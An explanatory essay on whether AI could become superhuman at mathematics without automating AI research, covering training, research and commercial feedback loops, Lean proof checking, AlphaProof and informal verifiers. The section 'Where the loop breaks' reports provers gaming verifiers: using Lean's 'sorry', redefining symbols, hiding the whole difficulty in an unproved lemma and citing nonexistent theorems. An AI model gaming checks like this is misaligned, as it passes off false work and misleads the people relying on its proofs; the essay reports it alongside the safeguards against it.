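# Can AI Keep Advancing in Mathematics Without Automating AI Research?

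## The claim and the three feedback loops it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at mathematics faster than at most other intellectual work. Nearly all the strongest ones are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Around 2021 these models struggled with grade-school arithmetic. By July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, was predicting in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would very shortly be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. Over the same years, the companies that build these models began using them in their own research, so AI now helps make better AI. Some of the progress in mathematics may therefore be a result of that help, and it is unclear how much would have happened without it.

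In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), AI alignment theorist Jacob Hilton called vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between 2029 and 2033. He thought this plausible even if AI never sped up AI research, and even if the same systems still did worse than people at most office jobs.

An AI is "vastly superhuman" here if, given a mathematical problem, it returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that makes the AI ten thousand times faster. Some open problems may be beyond anyone's reach in ten years, so an AI could meet the standard and still fail on them. Proving one famous theorem is not enough to meet it, because the standard covers whatever problem the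 user brings, and a laboratory that announces a theorem may have tried many others and failed. The standard does not cover choosing what to prove. One reader of Hilton's post objected that some mathematicians see the shortage of good questions as the real bottleneck in their field, and good questions are much harder to check than proofs.

The claim went far beyond the evidence available at the time. The most recent milestone Hilton cited was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where models from Google and OpenAI had each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that those five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Hilton relied more on the four years of progress than on the medal, and expected that progress to continue fairly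 smoothly, with breakthroughs or slowdowns of perhaps a year or two.

He also set two possibilities aside. One was that AI would speed up AI research, which would make superhuman mathematics unsurprising. The other was a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown, which could prevent superhuman mathematics along with other advances. Hilton did not think either was unlikely, and he warned that his scenario was probably a poor overall forecast. His forecast is conditional, so its meaning depends on exactly what the condition excludes.

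### Checking, training and AI research

Mathematics and parts of programming are formal domains, fields in which a fixed procedure can check whether an answer is right. A verifier does the checking. It can be a program that compares a number with an answer key, a second AI model that grades an argument, or a human referee.

The strictest proof verifier in common use is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Ordinary proofs are informal. To show that two even numbers add up to an even number, a mathematician writes that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) and trusts the reader to know why the rearrangement is allowed. In Lean, the author has to justify the rearrangement with a rule the system already contains, and a proof with a missing step fails. The check is mechanical and usually quick, even if the proof took a long time to find.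 Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, so a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the question mathematicians were asking.

A verifier is useful for training because it can score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent progress in mathematics and coding partly to models learning from whether their own attempts succeed. The supply of human-written solutions then no longer limits what a model can learn.

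*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines AI research as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It divides this work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them from crashing, look for bugs and build the simulated environments in which models practise. AI research would be fully automated if AI could do all of this work.

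### Three loops

In the training loop, a model learns from its own successful proofs. Suppose it can prove 200 of 1,000 practice theorems. It attempts each theorem fifty times, and the proof checker Lean accepts 3,000 of the 50,000 attempts. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that steps like those in the accepted proofs become more likely. On the next round the model proves 260 theorems. Learning from the proofs of the sixty new ones may bring still harder theorems within reach.

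The model in this example gets better without doing any AI research. Its parameters change, but the training program, the rule for adjusting the parameters and the method of choosing problems stay as people designed them.

The notation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish practice by a fixed method from AI research. C is a model's capabilities, T is the computing power used to train it, and A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, training the same skill takes half as much computing power. Practice by a fixed method raises C by using more T, without changing A, whereas AI research raises A.

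The research loop begins when AI contributes to A. Say the engineers ask the same model to look for waste in the training program, and it finds a rewrite that halves the computing power needed. They use the saving to train a better model, which finds further savings. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop runs A → C → Ȧ, where Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves. There are already small real examples. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists AI systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016) and a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022). The matrix result is both mathematics and a contribution to AI research, so the two activities can overlap. Even then, finding the algorithm is a separate step from using it to build the next system, and a proof about prime numbers has no such use.

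A research loop does not necessarily lead to runaway progress. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The usual technical name for the research loop is recursive self-improvement, and Ord uses that term even when humans do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Chan and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase even more narrowly, for a mathematical model in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Hilton's condition excludes not only an explosion but also the modest, steady help that AI might give AI researchers.

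In the commercial loop, a company sells its proof-trained model to software firms, which want it because it also writes good code. The company uses the revenue to buy twice as many chips, so in the next round the model can attempt every practice theorem a hundred times instead of fifty. It proves more theorems and improves, and sales rise again. Cunningham and colleagues write this loop as C → Y → Ṫ → T → C, where Y is the firm's revenue and Ṫ is the rate at which it adds computing power. The model proves theorems and writes code for customers, and people buy the chips, so no AI does AI research at any step.

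The commercial loop is the easiest of the three to observe from outside. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that "revenue funds the next leap." Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reported that the company's revenue had tripled to $20 billion as its computing power grew. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds that wider use brings feedback from the real world. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the leading AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year, and their revenues have grown four- to fivefold. These figures are consistent with a working commercial loop but don't measure its strength, because the same companies have also raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors betting on the future.

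In real laboratories, the loops feed into one another. One participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company, was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have built. Here the research loop feeds the training loop, because AI does an engineer's job and produces more material for models to practise on. Other cases are harder to classify. Laboratories now use language models on a massive scale to grade solutions, a task that once needed human judgement. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI progress as automated AI research, a definition so broad that it covers part of almost every modern training run. It seems more useful to ask whether the AI changes the method. By that test, a model that designs a better marking scheme is doing AI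 research, while one that marks proofs according to a fixed scheme is a verifier inside the training loop.

Hilton's condition switches off only the research loop. Human researchers still invent better methods, so A keeps rising at whatever pace they can manage. Companies still earn money and buy chips, and models still practise. Hilton needs at least some of this, since his route to superhuman mathematics requires "sufficient scale" as well as good practice problems and reliable checking. AI companies were already using their own best models for research in July 2025, so "without feedback loops" could mean either that this help disappears or that it stays frozen at its 2025 level. The more the models were already helping, the more these two readings differ.

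### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call mathematical progress independent of automated AI research may have any of three things in mind.

A gain is causally independent of the research loop if no AI did any of the research behind it. It is counterfactually independent if AI did help, but people would have reached the same result later without it. It is evidentially independent if learning of it gives an observer no reason to revise an estimate of when AI research will be automated.

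A laboratory's staff might write all their own code and train a model on proofs by a fixed method until it settles a famous conjecture. Causal independence holds in this case. Counterfactual independence does not apply, because its definition includes the word "later" and the staff had no AI help whose removal could have delayed the result. But if the training also taught the model to complete long arguments without mistakes, and it now debugs training programs better than the staff do, then the result is good reason to expect automated AI research sooner, so evidential independence fails.

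In a second laboratory, AI tools write most of the code for the training run, and the conjecture is settled a year earlier than it would have been if engineers had written all the code themselves. The gain is counterfactually independent of the research loop, because the conjecture would still have been settled without the tools, a year later. It is not causally independent, because AI did much of the work. It is not evidentially independent either, because a laboratory that saves a year this way has already automated a fair part of its engineering, and an outsider could guess this from the early date.

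The remaining combination is less obvious. Suppose an AI search finds a faster way to multiply matrices that no human would have found, and the proof-training run would have been too expensive without it. The gain then depended on AI's contribution. Suppose also that the last obstacle to automating AI research is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. Neither the matrix search nor the proofs provide evidence about research taste, so an observer who knows all this can keep the estimate unchanged. In practice, evidential independence is a matter of degree and depends on what the observer already knows. An employee who sees every day how much research the models do will learn less from a new theorem than a newspaper reader will.

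Hilton claims that superhuman mathematics could plausibly arrive by 2033 without automating AI research. The date makes the claim substantive, since anyone who expects human researchers to keep making progress would find it nearly obvious that superhuman mathematics would arrive eventually. The claim is also counterfactual, while any actual theorem comes from a world in which all three loops are running. A spectacular theorem therefore would not confirm the claim, and evidence that AI wrote the training code behind it would not refute the claim. Testing it requires estimating how long the same result would have taken with the research loop switched off.

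Hilton was more guarded about evidential independence. In the discussion under the post, he expected software tasks with easily checked results to stay close to mathematics, but said that AI research "might be a different story" and left it for another time. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pressed him on this point. Greenblatt agreed with the conclusion, and agreed more strongly if the condition was that AI could not yet fully automate AI research, but he worried about the condition itself. He expected that an AI that is cheaply and quickly superhuman at everything easy to check could take over much of the coding and some of the small experiments in an AI laboratory, and so accelerate AI research substantially. If he is right, it is hard to assume that the research loop contributes nothing once AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics, because the skill that meets Hilton's standard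 would help start that loop.

Later papers have not settled the question. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave a gap of the kind Hilton described. Cunningham and colleagues instead think it plausible that an acceleration would cover easy-to-verify tasks as a group, such as many parts of mathematics, coding in general, and algorithm optimisation, the last of which is itself AI research. Mathematics could then get far ahead of office work while staying level with that part of AI research, and a run of new theorems would be some evidence that it is advancing too.

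## How checkable answers turn computing power into mathematical skill

During training, the model uses computing power to attempt practice problems and learns from the attempts that a verifier accepts. Failed attempts use up computing power but do no other harm. The skill gained from a given amount of computing power depends mostly on the supply of suitable problems and on whether the verifier judges attempts correctly.

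### Problems of the right difficulty

Suppose a model has probability p of proving a theorem in a single attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, fifty attempts produce a proof 39% of the time, a hundred attempts 63%, and five hundred 99%. With p at 0.1%, the model needs five hundred attempts to reach 39%. If the model never learned, each tenfold drop in p would mean it needed about ten times as many attempts to find a proof.

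Training raises p, the chance that a single attempt produces a proof. If training on a few successes raises it from 1% to 10%, fifty attempts will almost always include a proof, and the laboratory can use the computing power it saves on theorems that used to have a 0.1% chance. Those theorems may also have become easier if their proofs use similar steps.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model often repeats its own mistakes, and some problems are beyond it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements that Google DeepMind and outside contributors have written in Lean. The paper also reports a test of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, on a hundred statements ranging from simple sanity checks to research theorems that people had already proved. AlphaProof proved 43.1% of them with 1,000 simulations, or passes through the tree of possible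 proof steps, and 48.7% with 16,000. If all the statements had been equally hard, and every thousand simulations had been a fresh attempt, the longer search would have proved nearly all of them. The comparison is loose because the simulations in one search build on one another, but it suggests that AlphaProof had almost no chance on about half of the statements, and that a longer search with the same model was a poor way to prove them.

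A model learns nothing from problems that it never solves or always solves. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, scores each attempt against the average of its group. Say a model attempts a theorem eight times, and the verifier gives 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. If three attempts succeed, the average is 0.375, so each success scores 0.625 and each failure −0.375, and the training program shifts the parameters towards the successes. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt equals the average and scores 0, so the parameters don't change. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, which is over 99% when p is one half but under 8% when p is 1% or 99%.

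Designers of theorem provers choose their problems accordingly. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) makes 32 attempts at each theorem, which makes hard ones more likely to produce both successes and failures. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) makes eight and keeps a theorem only if between one and five succeed, so it also drops theorems that the model has nearly mastered. Before this stage, the model imitates worked proofs, ordered from easy to hard. Reinforcement learning then added only modest gains, so most of the model's skill had already come from those ordered examples.

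### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a detailed example of the whole loop. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced it as a combination of a language model and AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

*AI for Mathematics*, a survey by Ju and Dong (2026), reports that AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and first trained on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It then learned to imitate human proof-writing in Lean from 300,000 examples, each pairing the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic, or step, that came next. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning on 80 million Lean statements.

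People had written far fewer than 80 million problems in Lean, so DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of its Gemini model to translate them into Lean, producing many different translations of each. Even a wrong translation could be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. If the translator drops a condition and turns a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it, and Lean can check the disproof.

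The search builds a proof one tactic at a time. Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The network might propose induction, which splits the goal in two: the case n = 1, and the step from any n to n + 1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls such a split an "AND node", because the search has to prove both parts. The network also estimates how promising each position is, and the search spends more time on the better ones. After many simulations, the number of times the search tried each tactic is a better guide than the network's first guess, because it reflects what happened further down the tree. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led to it.

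For the hardest problems, AlphaProof ran the training loop again on the problem itself. It generated variations of the problem, learned from those it could prove, and continued until it could prove the original. Rute (2024) relayed examples on the Lean community's chat forum from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

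Variations help because they supply problems of intermediate difficulty. Suppose each attempt to prove the target has a one in a million chance of success. A version restricted to even numbers might have a 5% chance, so fifty attempts would produce a proof 92% of the time. If learning from that proof raised the chance on the full problem to one in a thousand, a thousand attempts would then succeed 63% of the time. Without the variation, a 63% chance of success would take a million attempts.

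DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Even so, practice with a verifier had taken AlphaProof well beyond what its 300,000 human examples covered.

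Harmonic, an AI company, used a similar method a year later. The system in *Aristotle* (2025) attempts a problem along with lemmas, or intermediate results, that might help. If the problem stays unsolved, the system retrains on the records of its searches and tries again. With this retraining, it solved difficult problems that it had missed without it, using the same amount of search.

### A supply of new problems

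In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton compared mathematics with board games and video games, where automatic scoring that takes few resources had let fairly small research efforts produce superhuman AI. Games have an advantage over mathematics, though, because a theorem doesn't get harder as the prover improves. A program that plays Go against a copy of itself wins about half of its games at any level, so it always gets practice of suitable difficulty.

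A fixed set of human problems will eventually run out, because passing human level requires checking solutions that people could not have produced. Hilton thought that automatic problem generation and reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics would be enough to pass that level, given sufficient scale. The generated problems would need to cover most of the mathematics that people care about, and increase in difficulty gradually enough for a model at any level to find a next step. He thought the language models of 2025 might already be able to generate such problems, given careful prompting or some extra training.

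It now looks possible to produce problems in finely graded steps of difficulty. AlphaProof could build a graded series of easier problems around a single hard one. Ju and Dong also describe LEGO-Prover, which turns each lemma it has proved into new ones, for example by extending it to more dimensions or replacing a constant with a parameter. A small set of well-chosen problems can also be effective for training. Another system, ABEL, matched the best provers of its time after reinforcement learning on just 244 statements, although the standard was then low. ABEL solved only 7 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, according to the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

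Covering most of mathematics is harder, because new problems made from old ones tend to stay close to them. A generator also can't write a Lean problem about objects that nobody has defined in Lean. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, held over 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions by December 2025, yet that September the number theorist Alex Kontorovich could not state most of the theorems that interested him in Lean. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), he warned that formal libraries were growing more slowly than mathematics and would never catch up without automation. *Formal Conjectures* also covers mathematics unevenly, with over half of its statements in number theory and combinatorics.

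AI has begun to fill in the missing definitions. Ju and Dong describe Aria, an agent that breaks a statement into concepts and uses simpler ones to build any that Mathlib lacks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents Theo, an agent that formalises the main theorems of research papers, and tests it on seven papers. The sample is small, but these papers are the kind of material that Kontorovich could not express in Lean.

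AI can also help suggest new conjectures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for programs, to help formulate two variants of an old conjecture in graph theory. Their proof-writing agent, AlphaProof Nexus, then proved one of them. People helped choose the conjectures, so this still falls short of the automatic supply that Hilton had in mind.

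### Translation into Lean

Hilton regarded translation as "basically a coding problem" not far beyond the models of 2025. That describes half the task well, since models have become very good at writing statements that Lean accepts as well-formed. But a well-formed statement can still mean the wrong thing. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A translation that doesn't account for this can turn a sensible theorem into a false or trivial one without causing an error message.

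Results vary with the kind of mathematics. Ju and Dong report that Herald, an earlier translator, succeeded on over 96% of a set of competition-style problems. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 143 harder problems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its translations compiled, but only 57–62% were faithful to the original. The agent ran on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger models may do better.

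People make these mistakes too. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, nearly half of which misrepresented the original claim. A later audit of the hundred statements used to test AlphaProof found at least 14 more. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four had become impossible to prove, and three had become weaker. Sometimes the original problem is incomplete. Attempts to write one problem from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean showed that it needed several extra conditions, and it has since been reworded. In such cases, the translator has to work out what the mathematician meant.

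AI provers are useful for finding these errors, because a surprisingly easy proof often means that the statement was written incorrectly. AlphaProof Nexus proved two statements about the density of sets of numbers, but under the wrong reading of "density". After people clarified the wording, the agent solved the corrected versions too. For a separate set of problems about integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to show first that the Lean definition produced the right opening terms.

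Training can tolerate many mistranslations. When a theorem is distorted in translation, Lean can still correctly check a proof of the distorted statement, so the model can learn from it, provided that the statement isn't trivial and the practice set as a whole still resembles real mathematics. Errors matter much more when a mathematician asks a question and receives a proof of something else. Hilton's standard concerns the problem the user brings, so a superhuman prover with a translator that is right 60% of the time would not meet it. The user can help catch mistranslations by reading the statement before trusting the proof. Kontorovich would happily use an AI that produced ten formally verified papers a year, provided he could read the statements well enough to confirm that they matched what he wanted.

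### Checking proofs in ordinary language

A model could avoid translation if another AI could reliably check ordinary written proofs. Greenblatt proposed this in the discussion under Hilton's post. He strongly suspected that the 2025 Olympiad results from OpenAI and DeepMind came from better informal checking, with little help from Lean. He noted that human mathematicians have also improved mostly through informal checking, and he saw no strong reason why it should fail for AI. A good informal checker would also allow huge searches through ordinary proofs, and it might work on software tasks that lack a formal test.

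Hilton agreed that Lean had probably not driven the Olympiad results. But he guessed that training still relied on some ground truth, such as numerical answers or reference solutions written by people, which would not be available for problems beyond human ability. He granted that humans show informal checking can work in principle, but said machine learning systems are less robust by default. He added that AI was already better at using formal proof systems than most mathematicians. He therefore expected models to adopt Lean as one more tool, though he wasn't confident.

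Competition results soon supported Greenblatt. By Kontorovich's count, roughly half of the AI systems that claimed gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad worked purely in natural language. Later that year the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained with informal checking. DeepSeek trained a language model to find faults in written proofs and used its assessments to reward a proof-writing model, which also learned to look for faults in its own work before submitting it. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek used more computing power for checking, so that the checking model could label difficult new proofs automatically and then train on them. The finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

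Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, extends informal checking to research problems. One component writes a proof, a second looks for errors and a third revises. According to Ju and Dong, Aletheia solved 6 of the 10 problems in First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had already answered but not yet published. Aletheia uses its checker while it works on a problem, and human experts judged the final proofs. The result is evidence that informal checking can improve proofs, but weaker evidence about whether such a checker could train a model past the level of the experts.

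That step is difficult because even a small error rate in checking becomes serious as problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts are correct, 99% of the accepted proofs are correct too. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, that share falls to about 9%, and a model that trains on accepted proofs will train mostly on wrong ones. The training will also favour whatever kinds of mistake the checker tends to miss. The checker therefore has to keep improving to stop the share of wrong proofs from rising, and DeepSeek put extra resources into verification to try to achieve this.

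Long proofs add to the difficulty. Kontorovich calculated that an argument of a thousand independent steps, each 99% reliable, has about a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. Expert human checkers also miss errors. Ju and Dong recall a 1994 result in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that later work showed to be incorrect. A 1999 paper proved the opposite in dimension four. People have still built a great deal of mathematics on fallible checking, which is the core of Greenblatt's case.

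Developers now combine the two approaches. In late 2025 and early 2026, language models wrote candidate arguments in ordinary language for several of Erdős's problems, and agents such as Aristotle translated them into Lean so that a computer could check them. This is close to the tool use that Hilton expected. Greenblatt seems to have been right about how models reached gold-medal level, but Hilton's concern about ground truth applies mainly to conditions that the competition results don't test.

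### Using a verifier during the work

A model can use the verifier while solving a problem as well as during training. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is a loop around an ordinary language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose parameters stay fixed. The model writes part of a proof and Lean tries to compile it. If that fails, the model gets the error message and revises the proof. When a session ends without a complete proof, the model writes down what it has learned for the next session.

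A ten-step proof shows why this helps. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time and can check only the finished proof, about 11% of its attempts succeed, and it writes about 93 steps on average to get a correct proof. If Lean can reject each bad step at once, the average drops to 12.5 steps. Real proofs benefit less, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

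On the hundred-statement test in *Formal Conjectures*, access to Lean raised Claude Opus 5's score from 38.6% to 68.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 26.5% to 62.0%. With Lean, both did better than AlphaProof working alone, even though AlphaProof was trained specifically to write Lean proofs. The results were similar on the 2025 Putnam competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained to use tools for writing Lean proofs, solved 11 of the 12 problems. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 by connecting Claude Code, a general coding agent, to Lean and a theorem search engine.

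A prover can now reach a high level without its own training loop, but much of its ability comes from the general model it runs on. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained provers towards simple agent loops of this kind as language models improve. Their basic agent solved all nine Erdős problems that their most elaborate agent had solved, though it cost more on the harder ones.

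Spending more on each problem also produces more proofs. On the PutnamBench leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, a commercial system called Aleph Prover solved 500 of the 672 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. These gains are much larger than AlphaProof's gain from sixteen times as many simulations, although the two tests used different problems and system designs.

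### Where the loop breaks

Even if a translation is perfect, a model under pressure to pass the verifier can look for ways around it. Lean has a placeholder called *sorry*, useful in drafts, that closes any goal without proving it. More subtly, a model can redefine a symbol so that the theorem keeps its original wording but means something easier to prove. The evaluation in *Formal Conjectures* rejects proofs that contain *sorry*, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and uses separate programs to detect tampering. People also inspect the results, though a bug in Lean's core remains a theoretical risk. These precautions are mostly automated, so such cheating seems easier to control than mistakes in translation.

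The lack of partial credit is harder to fix. Lean rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense. On very hard problems, where every attempt fails, the model can't learn which ones came close. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to score individual steps as well as the whole proof. On a standard set of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each, this training improved the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points when only whole proofs were scored. The gain is small but useful, since Lean already provides the information needed to score the steps.

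Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a different solution in their more elaborate agents, using a cheaper language model to compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The model gives each proof a rating, like a chess player's, and the agent builds on the highly rated ones. In the best-rated proofs for problems the agent had failed to solve, the team found that it often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Explicit instructions did not stop this. Other highly rated proofs relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist. Giving partial credit this way meant relying again on an informal checker, with its weaknesses, although Lean still prevented any of these attempts from counting as a proof.

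Proof checkers such as Lean accept any valid proof, however pointless the result, and Hilton himself doubted that a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting. A shortage of this judgement may already be visible. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted a third more mathematics listings on the main preprint server between January and August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. They think AI partly explains the increase, though their comparison with other fields can't establish the cause. They identify verification, selection and attention as the main resulting constraints.

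Hilton's standard leaves the choice of problems to the user, so a model with poor taste could still meet it. But generating problems automatically requires some sense of which ones matter. A program can easily produce endless statements that are true, new and difficult, most of which no mathematician would ask about. A generator that selected only for difficulty could fill the practice set with them, and the model would improve mainly at solving problems that don't matter.

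## What drives progress with and without AI researchers

If a model has good problems and a reliable verifier, its progress in mathematics depends on the computing power used for training (T) and algorithmic efficiency (A). Their product, A × T, is called effective computing power. If a laboratory triples its training computing power and improves its methods so that they need half as much for the same result, its effective computing power rises sixfold. It should then get roughly the model that the old methods would have produced with six times the computing power.

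For the growth of A, most of the literature borrows an equation from the economics of innovation:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which combines researchers' work with the experiments they run, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

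Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ/A^β. Each discovery raises A and so lowers the growth rate, unless R rises enough to compensate. People therefore have to put in more research effort each year to keep improving their methods at the same percentage rate.

### With the research loop off

Without AI researchers, people do all the research and companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast these inputs have grown. The computing power used to train leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the total stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

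Estimates for A vary more. For the first stage of training on text, they range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to threefold, and one estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold. The threefold estimate is a safer guide to progress without AI help than the tenfold one, because it comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, when AI wrote little of the code in AI laboratories. The tenfold estimate dates from 2026 and may include some of the research loop's effect.

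Companies can also pay for more attempts at each problem, but research makes each attempt cheaper. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls about 3.2-fold a year, not counting better chips. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At the central rate, a budget that pays for 50 attempts at a theorem today will pay for about 520 in two years. If each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, the extra attempts raise the chance of finding a proof from 5% to 40%.

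Progress led by humans can also speed up suddenly. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks, rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster after September 2024. The first reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared at that time. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the approved code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in January 2025. The research loop therefore can't explain much of the initial jump, and a training method that people invented is a better explanation.

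### Baseline-years

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) measures progress in years at the recent rate, a unit that allows comparison between slow and fast periods. The paper puts that rate at roughly a tenfold increase in effective computing power per year and attributes half of it to hardware and half to software, a factor of about 3.2 each.

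A baseline-year is the amount of AI progress made in one year at the earlier reference rate. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one baseline-year equals a tenfold increase in effective computing power, so two equal a hundredfold increase. The speed-up factor is the current rate of progress divided by the reference rate, so a factor of 2 means two baseline-years of progress per calendar year.

The speed-up factor depends on the reference period. An observer who used 2022 to 2024 as the baseline would have measured a factor of 2 or 3 on the Epoch index soon afterwards, even though AI was doing little of the research. A high factor alone therefore does not show that the research loop is strong. A baseline-year also does not correspond to a fixed number of theorems, because some problems need far more additional skill than others.

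### What could slow down, and when

Some of the limits are close. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that training runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027, and that internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. The shortage of text affects mathematics less, because provers can train on generated problems.

Money limits how fast hardware can grow. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, and the average fall in the price of computing power over the past decade at about 30% a year. If prices kept falling at that rate and companies tripled the computing power they bought each year, their spending would have to roughly double annually, reaching about $5.6 trillion in 2029, or roughly a twentieth of the world economy. Even this may be optimistic, because the price of renting an older chip rose 50% in the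 first half of 2026. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows only 20% a year, so the rest of the growth has to come from better chips or from AI taking a larger share of production. AI companies' revenue has been growing fast enough to delay the spending limit, but tripling hardware every year looks hard to sustain into the 2030s.

Human research effort has a similar problem. A laboratory whose staff grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli cites for OpenAI, would need 64 times as many people after five years. If staff and experiments both stopped growing, human-led software progress would slow quickly. For example, if β is about 1, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, and A has been growing threefold a year, then under constant research effort A would rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

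A slowdown in hardware could also slow software progress. In one analysis that Tadepalli uses, changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training account for a 2,700-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, while changes that help equally at any scale account for only a 2.6-fold gain. If chip supplies stop growing, some gains of the first kind may stop too.

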